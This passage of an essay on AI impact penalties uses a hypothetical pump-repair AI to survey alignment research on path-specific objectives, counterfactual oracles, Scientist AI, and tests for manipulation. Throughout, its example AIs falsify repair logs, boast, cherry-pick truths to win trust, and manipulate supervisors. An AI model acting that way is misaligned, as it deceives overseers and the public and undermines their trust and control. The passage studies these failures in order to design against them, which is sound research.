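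They also proposed comparing worlds that share an announcement of success. Suppose the AI gives stock market advice, and its owners decide to announce that the advice was good if they are ten times richer in a year. The announcement, A, replaces O in the formula. The AI then has to leave the world looking like one in which the owners followed a random message, got lucky, and made the same announcement. The belief that the AI succeeded, and whatever people do because of it, no longer count as impact, but the message's other effects count again. If the advice made the owners rich and also persuaded them to hand the AI a bank, the bank would count as impact because ordinary luck would not explain it.

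For this to be safe, a lucky success can't be too improbable, because otherwise the world used for comparison is itself very strange. Armstrong and Levinstein's example is picking the best of a thousand stocks, where a random choice succeeds one time in a thousand. (They warn against making the announcement the AI's goal, since it is only loosely connected with what the owners want.)

A coherent message would still be evidence that the AI ran, because random noise would hardly ever produce one. Armstrong and Levinstein suggested putting another source of messages in the box, such as a chatbot, a person sworn to silence, or a random selection of messages from the internet. If the AI stays off, the substitute supplies the message, so a sensible sentence no longer shows that the AI ran. On its own, this change stops the belief that the AI is running from counting as impact, but beliefs about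 its ability still count. Any unusual skill would distinguish the AI from the chatbot, so its best course is to imitate the chatbot perfectly. Adding the announcement to the comparison avoids this problem, because the AI can then choose the best advice that the substitute might have given.

Exempting messages and announcements works for an AI that only answers questions. A repair robot has no single output to exempt, because people can see it, hear it and find its tools. Armstrong considered also exempting a camera feed of the AI at work, or even an observer's optic nerve, but said that filming the AI isn't safe.

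### Self-copying paint

Exempting follow-on effects is the most suitable of these methods for the pump, but it would also permit Arbital's self-copying paint. The paint's spread and the owners' surprise both follow from the AI finishing the job. Taylor and colleagues knew that follow-on effects and intended effects don't match perfectly. If a badly designed house collapses years later, the collapse is a follow-on effect of building it, while spending money on materials is not a follow-on effect of the finished house, yet only the collapse is a problem. They suggested that the AI also ask its operator about possible effects.

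In another of Filan's test cases, which he got from Armstrong, an AI is cooking for a swing voter before a very close election. It can make a normal breakfast or a "mega-breakfast" so delicious and nutritious that no one else could make it, and it knows that the voter will choose a different candidate after eating the mega-breakfast. The exemption would allow the mega-breakfast, because the change in the vote is a reaction to a task done well. Filan was unsure but leaned towards the normal breakfast. In a similar case, he worried that an AI free to tip many close decisions could put a lot of pressure on important features of the world.

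Arbital discusses a rule that doesn't refer to human values, in which the penalty exempts the consequences that most ways of doing the task have in common. Most ways of painting a car pink lead people to notice that it's pink, but only a few lead to the paint eating bystanders, so the rule could exempt people's surprise at the color and still penalize the harm from the paint. This seems to work for the pump at first, since nearly every repair leads residents to notice the water, and hardly any involves a false log or a boast.

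But the result depends on which repairs the designer includes. If human mechanics do most of them, almost none will lead a neighbouring town to buy an AI, so those purchases count as impact. If only AIs do them, the purchases may be typical and therefore exempt. Arbital has no rigorous way to choose which repairs to include. It also points out that a typical result can be the wrong standard. An AI that shuts down a nuclear plant should try to prevent any release of radioactivity, even if most ways of shutting one down release some. The rule is more useful for identifying concealment as abnormal than for deciding how far a normal reaction should extend.

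*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) discusses solutions that change the task score or the baseline. One option is to reward the AI in every state where the task remains complete, so that it loses points if it puts the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. Another is to restart the inaction baseline whenever the AI earns a reward, which makes the finished task part of the default.

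Neither fix does much about awareness. An AI rewarded for each day the pump runs has a reason to keep it running, but if beliefs count, it can still improve its score by falsifying the log. Restarting the baseline helps more, because residents then notice the running pump on both sides of the comparison, but self-copying paint also spreads on both sides. Krakovna's remedy for delayed effects is to add rollouts at the restart. Those would detect the paint, but if they ran far enough ahead, they would also detect the neighbouring towns' purchases. On AXRP the following year, Krakovna called this kind of fix "a bit hacky" and had no good answer to how a penalty could separate the benefits of a cancer cure from the pollution of a new power plant.

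Arbital's fallback is for the designers to approve a few consequences by name and have the AI minimise everything else, or report the largest remaining effects to its operators. This seems the most workable reply for a narrow job. The council could approve residents learning about the repair and other towns asking about it, while still penalising the effects of boasting. But the council would have to anticipate the reactions it wanted, which gets harder as the task grows.

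### Getting people to do it instead

The promoted repair is a problem even without exotic paint. If the penalty leaves out all effects that come through people's beliefs and μ is 1, exaggeration still scores higher, 9 points to 8.

A strict exemption for follow-on effects would work better here than a blanket one. The open repair has belief-mediated effects of 30, and the promoted repair has 40. If the extra 10 come from the exaggeration, they don't result from the pump working, so they stay in the penalty and the promoted repair scores 12 − 3 − 10 = −1. But the AI would have to work out which purchases were due to the repair and which to the exaggeration, when many councils will have heard about both. The AI could also build the publicity into the repair by restarting the pump at noon in front of a crowd.

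Raising μ can also help. If all belief-mediated effects are exempt, the open repair scores higher than the promoted one when μ is above 2, and higher than doing nothing when μ is below 5. At μ = 3, the open repair scores 4 and the promoted repair 3. This works only because the publicity adds 1 to the direct effects. If it added less than 0.4, the open repair would not score highest at any value of μ, and a few sentences in a report could easily add less than that.

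Armstrong raised the possibility of reducing the penalty on effects that pass through the output channel instead of removing it. A designer could treat beliefs the same way, but at μ = 1 this fails in the pump example. The promoted repair scores highest if the penalty counts less than a tenth of the belief-mediated effects, the secret repair scores highest if it counts more, and all three repairs score 5 at exactly a tenth. Setting μ = 2 and counting one twentieth of those effects does select the open repair, which scores 3, against 2 for the promoted repair and 0 for the secret one. But the designer would have to get both numbers right without knowing in advance how large the reactions will be.

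In Turner's terms for the two sides of this dilemma, an AI is *clingy* if it stops other people from having effects as well as avoiding them itself, and *scapegoating* if it gets other people to cause them for it. To avoid clinginess, Turner compared what happens when the AI acts with a simulation in which it does nothing, but people behave as though they had seen it act. The neighbouring council buys its system in both cases, so the purchase cancels out.

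That doesn't work when people can react only because the AI has physically changed something. If the AI pushes a vase within someone's reach and they decide to break it, they can't break it in the simulation, so the AI is penalised for the breakage. Turner's final version makes a separate comparison for each step of the AI's plan. It penalises an effect only if the effect depends on the AI acting at that step and appears in the actual outcome.

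This stops the AI from being clingy by assuming that nobody can corrupt the people around it. An AI that can coerce them avoids the penalty by having them do its work. Turner could not find a way, without judging which kinds of influence are acceptable, to distinguish someone who breaks a vase at gunpoint from someone who sees the AI do something and decides to break a vase. He listed ways an AI might cause a forest fire. It could light the fire, persuade someone to light it, predictably incite someone without intending to, or set off a longer chain of events that convinces someone. If the AI had complete foresight, he didn't see a significant difference in its responsibility across these cases. An exaggerated report about a pump would be somewhere in the middle of that list.

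Krakovna agreed that ignoring human reactions could be very bad for this reason, but wasn't convinced that counting them has to make an AI clingy. Holding people in stasis would itself be a large effect, so a penalty on reactions might lead the AI to avoid undue influence instead. This is a good reply to the fear that an AI would take control of everyone around it, but a weaker reply to the fear of concealment, because falsifying a log takes very little effort and doesn't restrict what people do.

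Filan has a test case for each side of the trade-off. In the first, an AI learns in the evening that its supervisor will probably ask it to usher in an ice age the next day, and it could manipulate the supervisor into asking it to set the table for lunch instead. In the second, an AI would score highest if tiny robots ate the world, but making a tasty sandwich would score almost as well. It can release the robots, make the sandwich, or talk people into building the robots. Filan believed that every published method, in its default form, failed the first test, and that all the ones he knew of passed the second by making the sandwich. The second result gives little support to leaving reactions out. Filan explains that an AI may get people to release the robots if the penalty doesn't count their actions against it.

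Klassen and colleagues tried penalizing the harm that comes from people's beliefs, but not the change in belief itself. In a small simulated kitchen, a robot cooks a meal and leaves, and then a person comes in to fetch something. The person can't see into closed cupboards and didn't see what the robot did. The robot's reward includes how well the person is expected to do afterwards, given what they have observed. This robot gave up 4 points of its own to put dishes and utensils back where the person would look for them. A robot with an ordinary reward put everything in one cupboard, so the person lost 7 points, or couldn't complete the task at all if they would look in only one place.

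A penalty like this could exempt a council's purchase of a system that serves it well and still count a bad purchase that followed from a boast. But calculating it requires knowing what people want, so it can't measure impact without human values. It can also favour hiding the truth. In another of the kitchen experiments, the robot closed a cupboard so that the person wouldn't see some expired food, eat it and get sick. If the AI's boasts did residents no harm, the penalty also wouldn't stop it from seeking the 2 points that come from their trust. A path-specific objective would remove those points from the score.

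## The case for removing the AI's incentive to steer beliefs

In the pump example, the AI has a reason to boast because it gets 2 points for residents' trust. Counting the boast's effects in the penalty led the AI to hide its work, and exempting them made boasting the highest-scoring option. Another approach is to remove the 2 points. The AI calculates its score as though people would believe the same things about it whatever it did, so its score neither rises nor falls when they come to trust it, whether because of a boast or a good repair.

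Removing the AI's incentive to steer beliefs is different from rewarding it for keeping beliefs as they are. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) make the same distinction about preferences. They would often prefer a system with no incentive to change people's preferences to one with an incentive to preserve them, because people should be free to change their minds when they meet good arguments or evidence.

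### Delicate parts of the world

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the world *delicate* if it is both subtle, meaning designers would find it hard to write a reward for it, and manipulable, meaning deliberate action on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs might be an example, since there may be no acceptable ranking of beliefs for a designer to write down. A part of the world can also be delicate because somebody else relies on it to measure the agent's performance. The council relies on the AI's reputation in this way when it decides who gets the second pump, and that reputation is less informative if the AI has been trying to influence it.

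Farquhar and colleagues stop the agent from using the delicate part as a means to an end, but they don't try to protect it from change. In their simplest demonstration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path 10, but a person is standing on the short path next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues scored their agent as though the person would stay on the path whatever it did. Pushing then gains nothing, so the agent goes the long way. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short path.

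### Scoring an action with beliefs held fixed

Applied to the pump, the calculation has three steps:

1. Predict what people would believe about the AI if it took the null action.
2. For each possible action, predict the score if people held those beliefs and everything else responded to the action as usual.
3. Choose the action with the highest score.

Let U(a, b) be the AI's whole score, task points minus penalty, when it takes action a and people hold beliefs b. Write B_a for the beliefs they would form after action a, and B_∅ for the beliefs they would hold after the null action. An ordinary AI looks for the action with the highest expected U(a, B_a). This one looks for the highest expected U(a, B_∅). Compared with doing nothing, the action's value is

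NDE(a) = E[U(a, B_∅)] − E[U(∅, B_∅)]

This is the *natural direct effect*, which Judea Pearl defined in his work on causation. It is the change in score that the action would produce if people's beliefs stayed as they would have been without it. It is called "natural" because the designer doesn't pick those beliefs. A *path-specific objective* generalizes this by letting the designer choose which causal routes from action to score count.

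With μ = 1, the pump example comes out like this:

| What the AI does | Task score without trust | Direct effects | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open repair | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Secret repair | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Promoted repair | 10 | 3 | 7 |

The open repair scores best. The belief-mediated effects of 30 and 40 drop out because they depend on people learning about the AI, which nobody does in this calculation. The promoted repair loses its 2 points for the same reason, since a council that thinks the AI has been idle won't give it a second pump.

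The result also depends less on μ than it did when the designer only exempted these effects from the penalty. The open repair now beats the other three options at any μ between 0 and 5, and would do so no matter how little the publicity added to the direct effects. The designer still needs a μ above about 0.35 to rule out the reckless repair, which leaves a wide range to choose from.

The same idea has been useful in work on shutdown. *Human Control* (2023) describes a proposal by Jessica Taylor in which an agent prepares for a possible shutdown instruction but plans as if it couldn't affect the chance of receiving one. The paper treats the proposal as a special case of a path-specific objective.

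The designer still has to estimate B_∅. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to simulate how the delicate part would develop if the agent followed a trustworthy default policy, which for the pump could mean standing idle. If that is too difficult, the designer can use a rule for how opinions usually drift, or assume they stay at today's values. The estimate must not depend on the action the AI is considering, or the AI could gain by influencing the estimate.

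### Learners that changed their users unasked

A training method can bring out an incentive to influence people without anyone intending it. Krueger and colleagues studied this in 2020 in systems whose predictions change the people they are predicting. A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by learning its users' tastes or by making those tastes easier to predict. Its designers want it to do the first, but the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

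In one test, a program played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered its reward by half a point on the current step and raised it by a full point on the next. Krueger and colleagues trained it to maximise only the current step's reward, so it should have defected every time, and with a basic learning algorithm it almost always did. They then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many learners now cooperated, although the rewards hadn't changed. One likely reason is that the selection favoured learners whose earlier cooperation had raised their current rewards. But selection wasn't the only possible cause, because Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, kept cooperating in three of five runs without it.

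Krueger and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulated news recommender. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and its users' interests drifted faster and further. The extra drift appeared only among learners that were right more than 60% of the time, so weaker ones may not have been able to exploit the incentive. The researchers built the simulation so that seeing an article always increased a user's interest in its topic. It therefore shows that changing the training method can speed up such drift, but it doesn't measure how much drift real recommenders cause.

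As a remedy, they rotated learners through separate copies of the simulated world, so that no learner stayed to benefit from the changes it had made. This mostly worked in the simple tests but not in the recommender.

Farquhar and colleagues later used the same recommender to test path-specific objectives. They selected learners by the score each would have had if users' interests had not responded to its recommendations. Interests drifted less than under ordinary training, and the recommender was about as accurate. Some drift remained because the simulated users grew fonder of whatever they saw, and even random recommendations changed their interests somewhat.

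Farquhar and colleagues had expected this limit. Removing an incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. The simulated users were not stable in this sense. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable system to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but stays shut if someone fumbles with it.

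These simulations were very small. Later research studies language models that learn from their users' approval, as in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024).

### An oracle scored only when nobody reads it

With a path-specific objective, the AI has to imagine people who haven't learned anything from its action. If the AI is an *oracle*, which only answers questions, designers can actually keep people from learning anything from its answer. Although an oracle only answers questions, it can influence the world through what its readers do. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assumed the worst case, an oracle of unlimited intelligence that could write at least one answer that would eventually get it released.

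Their *counterfactual oracle* works as follows:

1. The oracle gives its answer. A chance event, which they call an erasure, decides whether anyone will see it.
2. Usually there is no erasure. The oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.
3. Occasionally there is an erasure. Nobody ever reads the answer, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for its accuracy.

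The reward is I × S(F, o), where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question and o is the oracle's answer. S is an accuracy measure, such as −(F − o)², that is highest on average when the oracle reports what it expects. The oracle therefore does best by giving the expected value of F in the case where nobody reads the answer. It gains nothing by manipulating readers, because the reward is zero whenever anyone reads the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws this as two copies of the world, with the reward depending only on the copy in which nobody reads the answer.

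Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the figure predicted. The network's error fell to zero for answers that nobody saw, but not for the ones people read. For example, a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if the network predicted 6. The network would have had to predict 10.5 to be right about this company after publication, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. A forecast like this, which comes true once people react to it, is a *fixed point*.

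Whether the unread forecast is useful depends on the question. If the council asks when the pump will next fail, the answer "in March, if nobody hears this" lets it service the pump in February. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. (The paper's version puts the erasures only in the imaginary world that the AI uses for planning.) But a council deciding whether to publish a forecast also needs to know what publication would do.

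The design has practical limits too. The automatic system must be able to check the answer, so the oracle can say whether a medical treatment works only if someone will test the treatment even if the answer is erased. People also must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first might foresee this and predict a world in which they read the second one's answer. And the method suits answers better than repairs, because a machine can hide an answer from people more easily than it can hide the return of a town's water.

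### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI, a predictor with no stake in the effects of its predictions. In the original version, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the system learns to estimate probabilities from a fixed set of data, and outside events don't affect its training objective. Its answers would still influence readers. Sometimes any of several predictions could come true if the system made it, so even an honest predictor might in effect choose among futures. The proposal would let users ask what would happen if the output had no influence, for instance because someone deleted it immediately. A second copy of the system could then judge whether revealing the answer would do harm.

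Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that reading such an answer makes its assumption false. If the outcome depends on what the reader comes to believe, the answer describes a situation the reader is not in.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) allows the predictor to forecast the effects of its own answers. For example, it can estimate how likely an event would be if the system published a particular figure. But training may not reward or penalize the predictor for anything that follows from a published answer. Designers also may not choose between two trained versions by comparing their accuracy after release, though they may use what happened as ordinary data for training a later version. Krueger and colleagues' results with population-based training are a good reason for this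 rule. If designers keep whichever version was more accurate after release, they may be keeping the one that made people easier to predict.

Bengio and colleagues also propose a formal test of whether a predictor favours some futures over others. If two futures are equally likely under its starting assumptions, swapping them should swap its predictions in the same way. Their example is a marker that moves one step left or right at a time, where publishing any forecast between 25% and 75% makes it accurate. A predictor could steer the marker simply by choosing its forecasts. Under the test, a predictor that gives a 70% chance of a step right at position −3 must give a 70% chance of a step left at position 3. It therefore can't steer the marker to 5, because that would require predicting a step right as more likely at both positions. As Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, it could still steer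 the marker to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

When a question has several fixed points, separate code, not the predictor, chooses between them using written rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the answer with the least predicted harm. A guardrail also withholds an answer if giving it, rather than no answer, would raise the predicted probability of a specified harm by too much. Heitzig would instead remove the choice. Suppose a startup's chance of success would become 10%, 80% or 90% if the oracle announced that figure. One version of Heitzig's rule would report the range from 10% to 90%. Investors may still react to the range, but the oracle hasn't chosen among the three figures.

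Scientist AI isn't evidence that such indifference works in practice, because its safety case is an argument about a design. LawZero, the research organisation Bengio founded, says that the argument rests on assumptions and doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor. The last gap matters for the pump, because a predictor can't repair anything. The 2025 proposal warned that a user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach a goal, then carrying out the answers. An agent built that way to look after the pump would again have a task and might gain from being trusted.

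### Effects that nobody aims at

The most obvious objection to indifference is that the open repair still has its belief-mediated effects of 30. Other towns still buy the system and change their staffing. The score doesn't limit these effects, so the AI would choose the same repair even if they were 3,000.

People who favour indifference can reply that these are other people's decisions, and that an AI shouldn't prevent them when they follow from accurate news. This is convincing if the news is accurate and the towns understand it. If not, much depends on whether beliefs about the AI are stable. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already encounter influences from many directions. Opinions about a new kind of system at the waterworks are probably less stable, since residents have little experience of it and may have few other sources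 of information.

An AI can also push beliefs in one direction without gaining from the change. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a user for whom the most interesting content also happens to be radicalising. At the pumping station, the quickest log entry might be one that leaves out every doubt about the repair. The AI writes it to save time, and after fifty such entries the council believes the AI's repairs never fail.

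If the designer put these effects back into the penalty, the AI would go back to hiding its work, even with the 2 points left out of the task score.

A separate limit on specified harms, like the guardrail in Scientist AI, is more promising because it doesn't penalise harmless reactions. But it requires the designer to define harm, which impact penalties were meant to make unnecessary. Bengio and colleagues describe what counts as harm as a very difficult question and don't resolve it. The limit could also bring back concealment. If the guardrail blocked the open repair because of how people would react, the secret repair would be the best option left.

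A second difficulty is that the AI needs a causal model good enough to separate the routes. A working pump improves both the water supply and the AI's reputation. To measure the natural direct effect by experiment, the town would need a working pump while public opinion stayed as it would have been if the pump were still broken. Farquhar and colleagues accept that, beyond a single time step, experiments can't identify these effects without further assumptions, though a simulation can. A mistake in the model could make the AI prefer the promoted repair again. If the AI attributed only half a point of the 2 to trust, the promoted repair would score 12 − 0.5 − 3 = 8.5 and beat the open repair.

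Farquhar and colleagues have a partial answer. Even a crude estimate, such as assuming beliefs stay as they are today, removes the incentive as long as the estimate doesn't depend on the AI's action. The scores may be inaccurate, but the AI can't improve them by changing anyone's mind. This works only if the model includes every way beliefs affect the score. A model that treated the second pump as luck would leave the 2 points in place.

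The designer also has to decide which beliefs to hold fixed, a problem similar to the one raised by exempting follow-on effects. Suppose part of the task score depends on residents using the water again, which they do after reading the AI's notice that it is safe. Their belief is about the water, but it depends on their trust in the AI. If the designer holds that belief fixed, an honest notice adds nothing to the score, but if the designer lets it vary, the AI can raise its score by declaring the water safe too early.

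Finally, an indifferent AI has no reason to correct a misunderstanding. Suppose residents wrongly think the AI also tests the water for bacteria, and stop boiling it. If telling them the truth would add 0.1 to the direct effects, the open repair would score 7.9 with the correction and 8 without it. The correction has no benefit in this calculation, which holds everyone's beliefs about the AI fixed. The AI may also benefit from a mistake it didn't set out to cause, just as the agent in the ice cream example took the short path once the person was already in the river. If the council already overrates the AI and offers it a second pump, the AI has no reason to refuse.

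Designers could respond by making an accurate log part of the task and checking it against the station's sensors. The reward would then depend on what the AI wrote, regardless of what anyone believed. If an accurate log were worth 1 point, the open repair would score 9, while the promoted and secret repairs would stay at 7 and 5. The AI would then have a reason to record the truth about its repair, but still no reason to find out whether the residents had understood it.

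## The case for counting only deception and manipulation

A town keeps a repair log so that people will believe what they read in it. If the log is accurate and the council trusts the AI more after reading it, the council has learned something, and it's hard to see why the AI should be penalised. On this view, the designer should penalise the AI for producing a belief dishonestly, not for how much the belief changed or what people did as a result. The AI could share accurate information about itself without penalty, and might even be required to.

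Suppose the designer of the pump AI leaves belief-mediated effects out of the penalty, keeps μ at 1, and subtracts 20 points for each falsehood the AI plants. The AI plants one in the log when it makes the secret repair, and one about its own skill when it makes the promoted repair. The last row is a new option.

| What the AI does | Task score (u) | Direct effects | Planted falsehoods | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
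| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open repair | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Secret repair, with a falsified log | 10 | 5 | 1 | −15 |
| Promoted repair | 12 | 3 | 1 | −11 |
| Repair promoted with selected truths | 12 | 3 | 0 | 9 |

The open repair beats the other three original options, and the penalty doesn't have to be exactly 20 points. Without it, the promoted repair leads the open one by one point. A checker that caught one boast in ten would be enough to put the open repair ahead, because the expected loss from boasting would be 2 points. If the checker caught fewer than one in twenty, the promoted repair would score higher again.

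In the new option, the AI has made fifty repairs, five of which failed within a month. It sends the council a true account of only ten that held. The council's trust is worth 2 points, as before, and the AI scores 9. To prevent this, the designer needs a definition of manipulation that covers more than lying.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) uses "persuasion" for any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. Manipulation is persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and human autonomy. Deception is manipulation in which someone deliberately causes false beliefs. Rational persuasion, which appeals to reasoning and evidence, is more benign than manipulation.

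True sentences can deceive under that definition. If the AI picked its ten successes to make the council conclude that its repairs never fail, it deliberately caused a false belief. The designer could subtract the 20 points for the belief instead of the sentence, and the selected truths would score −11.

A more careful AI could avoid that charge too. Its report might open with a photograph of a child drinking from a tap and give the correct failure rate on page nine. Nobody ends up with a false belief, but some councillors vote for the AI because of the photograph. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) would probably class this as manipulation, because it defines manipulation as exploiting weaknesses in how people make judgements and gives emotional framing as an example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a distinction experts often draw, in which manipulation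 means influencing people towards some goal without their full awareness or understanding. The photograph is harder to classify on that basis, since the councillors can see what it is. The report also notes that researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

The disagreement is even wider across professions. According to *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), manipulation may mean undermining a patient's consent through deception in medicine, tricking voters in politics, and inducing someone to do something they did not originally intend in law. Read literally, the legal definition would cover an accurate log that led the council to dismiss its contractor, so a designer who adopted it would again penalise honest reports.

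### Testing for intent

Several of these definitions depend on what the influencer meant to do, so a designer needs a test of intent that works on a program. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) uses one from earlier work on structural causal games, which are diagrams showing how the choices of several agents affect one another and the world. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for preferring its policy to some alternative. This is so when the agent would be willing to switch to the alternative if the outcome were going to happen anyway.

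The paper's example has a defender, who is usually strong but occasionally weak, and an attacker, who sees only whether the defender stands firm or retreats. The defender does best by always standing firm, which makes it look strong, and the attacker does best by attacking only if the defender retreats. If the attacker were certain not to attack, the defender would choose the honest policy of standing firm when strong and retreating when weak. So a weak defender stands firm to prevent an attack.

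The same test works on the pump AI. Before any penalty for falsehoods, the promoted repair scores 9 and the open repair 8. Suppose the council will trust the AI whatever it does, so that both repairs earn the extra 2 points. The open repair then scores 10, while the promoted repair still scores 9. The AI would switch to the open repair, which shows that it was boasting to gain trust. The selected truths have the same scores, so they fail in the same way. The definitions refer only to behaviour, so the test doesn't require looking inside the AI, but somebody does have to work out how the AI would behave in a town where its reputation was already secure.

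The hurried log entry is a harder case. An AI that leaves out its doubts to save time would leave them out even if the council's good opinion were guaranteed. So it doesn't intend to mislead anyone, but the council may end up as wrong about the AI as it would be after a boast. The designer could penalize every false belief the AI causes, intended or not. But then the AI would be penalized whenever a resident misread an honest notice, which would give it a reason to write as few notices as possible.

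### How people would otherwise have changed

Two papers led by Micah Carroll, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, leave intent aside and compare where people end up with where they would have ended up otherwise. The first, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), studies feeds that change what their users like. The researchers listed a few "safe shifts" that they trusted and treated large departures from these as suspect, without trying to define a bad change. One safe shift was no change from the user's initial preferences. Another was the change the user would have undergone with a feed of random items, which stands in for having no recommender.

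They measured the departure like this:

D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ]

Here xₜ describes the item the user picked at time t, and uₜ describes the user's preferences at that time. Their product is how much the user enjoys the item. The second product rates the same item by the preferences the user would have had under the safe shift. D is large if users enjoy items they would otherwise have liked little.

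In a simulation by Carroll and colleagues, a recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49 when rated by the preferences it had produced. It scored −0.08 by the users' initial preferences and −1.09 by the preferences that a random feed would have produced. The researchers then trained a second recommender on all three ratings together. Its engagement score was lower, at 5.28, but the other two scores rose to 6.21 and 4.57. Some improvement was expected because they trained it on those scores, so the useful finding is that engagement fell by about 30%. They had also designed the simulation so that shifting users' preferences would increase engagement. With real users, a designer would have to estimate preferences from past choices. When the researchers tried this on their simulated users, they overestimated the first recommender's total score, at 8.91 instead of 6.33, but it still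 ranked well below the second.

This method does not measure whether anyone was honest. A good teacher would have a large D, because she moves students far from where random reading would have taken them. Carroll and colleagues accept that their list of safe shifts is incomplete, so the method will penalize some harmless policies.

The comparison with a random feed could still help with selected truths. If the council drew ten of the AI's fifty repairs at random, it would expect one failure, but the ten the AI chose contained none. One such set proves little, because a random ten would contain no failures about 31% of the time, but three separate random draws would all contain none only about 3% of the time. A penalty on the gap between the AI's selections and random ones would discourage this kind of promotion without anyone having to judge whether a particular sentence was unfair, though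 it would not address the photograph.

The second paper is broader. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use θ (the Greek letter theta) for a person's whole cognitive state, meaning anything that affects how the person rates what the AI does, including beliefs and emotions. An AI's policy influences the person if θ is likely to develop differently under that policy than under inaction:

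P(θ₀, θ₁, … | policy) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | inaction)

By this definition, the open repair influences everyone whose opinion changes after hearing about it. It is a definition of influence in general, so the paper needs something else to identify the acceptable kind. Its main candidate is *unambiguous desirability*. Write V_θ(policy) for the total score that the person would expect to give a policy if they judged everything from state θ. The policy is unambiguously desirable if

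V_θ(policy) ≥ V_θ(inaction) for every θ that the person could reach

Every version of the person that the AI could bring about must find the policy at least as good as the AI doing nothing.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the problem with Bob, whose AI can show him conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first one at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. An AI that adds up his ratings as they come in has a positive total after the third. Yet the original Bob would never have wanted any of this, so the policy isn't unambiguously desirable. A boast about the pump could fail this test for the same reason. The councillor, now convinced, is pleased to hand over the second pump, but would have refused last week, while still sceptical. An accurate report could pass, provided that both versions of the councillor prefer the outcome.

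The paper's description of its baseline differs slightly from its formula. The description uses a world where the system doesn't exist, while the formula uses one where it exists and does nothing. If the mechanic left town on first hearing about the AI, the formula would not count his departure.

The test's greater weakness is that it is too cautious. Carroll and colleagues found that in many settings inaction may be the only policy that passes. If the council applied the test to each resident separately, one mechanic who preferred the old arrangement could block the repair. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives in all, and each one either allowed influence that people might not want or was too cautious to be practical.

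One of the eight judges the AI by the states that people would have reached without its influence, which is close to the path-specific approach of Farquhar and colleagues. The paper's counterexample, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. Left alone, he never acts on this ambition. An AI that takes the ambition as fixed will encourage him to write, and he becomes a poet and hates it. The AI has caused his change of heart, even though it gains nothing from it.

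### When the law requires people to know

The law requires some changes in people's beliefs about an AI. Under Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, providers must design AI systems intended to interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. The duty does not apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person, or to some systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime. The notice must be clear and must come no later than the first interaction. As adopted, the Act applies this duty from 2 August 2026.

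Suppose the pump AI also answers the station's telephone, and 400 residents call during the outage. Each caller first hears a legally required notice that an AI is speaking. If the penalty covers every change in belief, the AI loses points for all 400 notices, and it could avoid this by not answering the phone. The notices carry no penalty if only deception and manipulation count.

The broader penalty could still work, because the duty falls on the provider, who can use a recorded message that plays whatever the AI does. If the baseline is an idle AI and the message plays there too, it adds nothing to the penalty. But somebody has to think of this in advance for every fact people are entitled to know.

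The notice tells callers only that they are talking to an AI. The provider doesn't have to tell them what the AI did to the pump or how often its repairs fail. An AI that mends pumps and never speaks to residents probably falls outside this duty. The council could add its own requirements, such as making every report begin with the number of repairs made and the number that failed. People may not take in these figures, but requiring them would leave the AI much less room to choose what to report.

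Requiring the AI to include certain facts doesn't stop it from also including the photograph. A path-specific objective would remove its reason for doing so by leaving the 2 points for trust out of the task score. The repair promoted with selected truths would then score a point less than the open repair, as the boast did. A designer could combine the two approaches, using the penalty for falsehoods to keep the log accurate and the path-specific objective to stop the AI from trying to win the council's favor.

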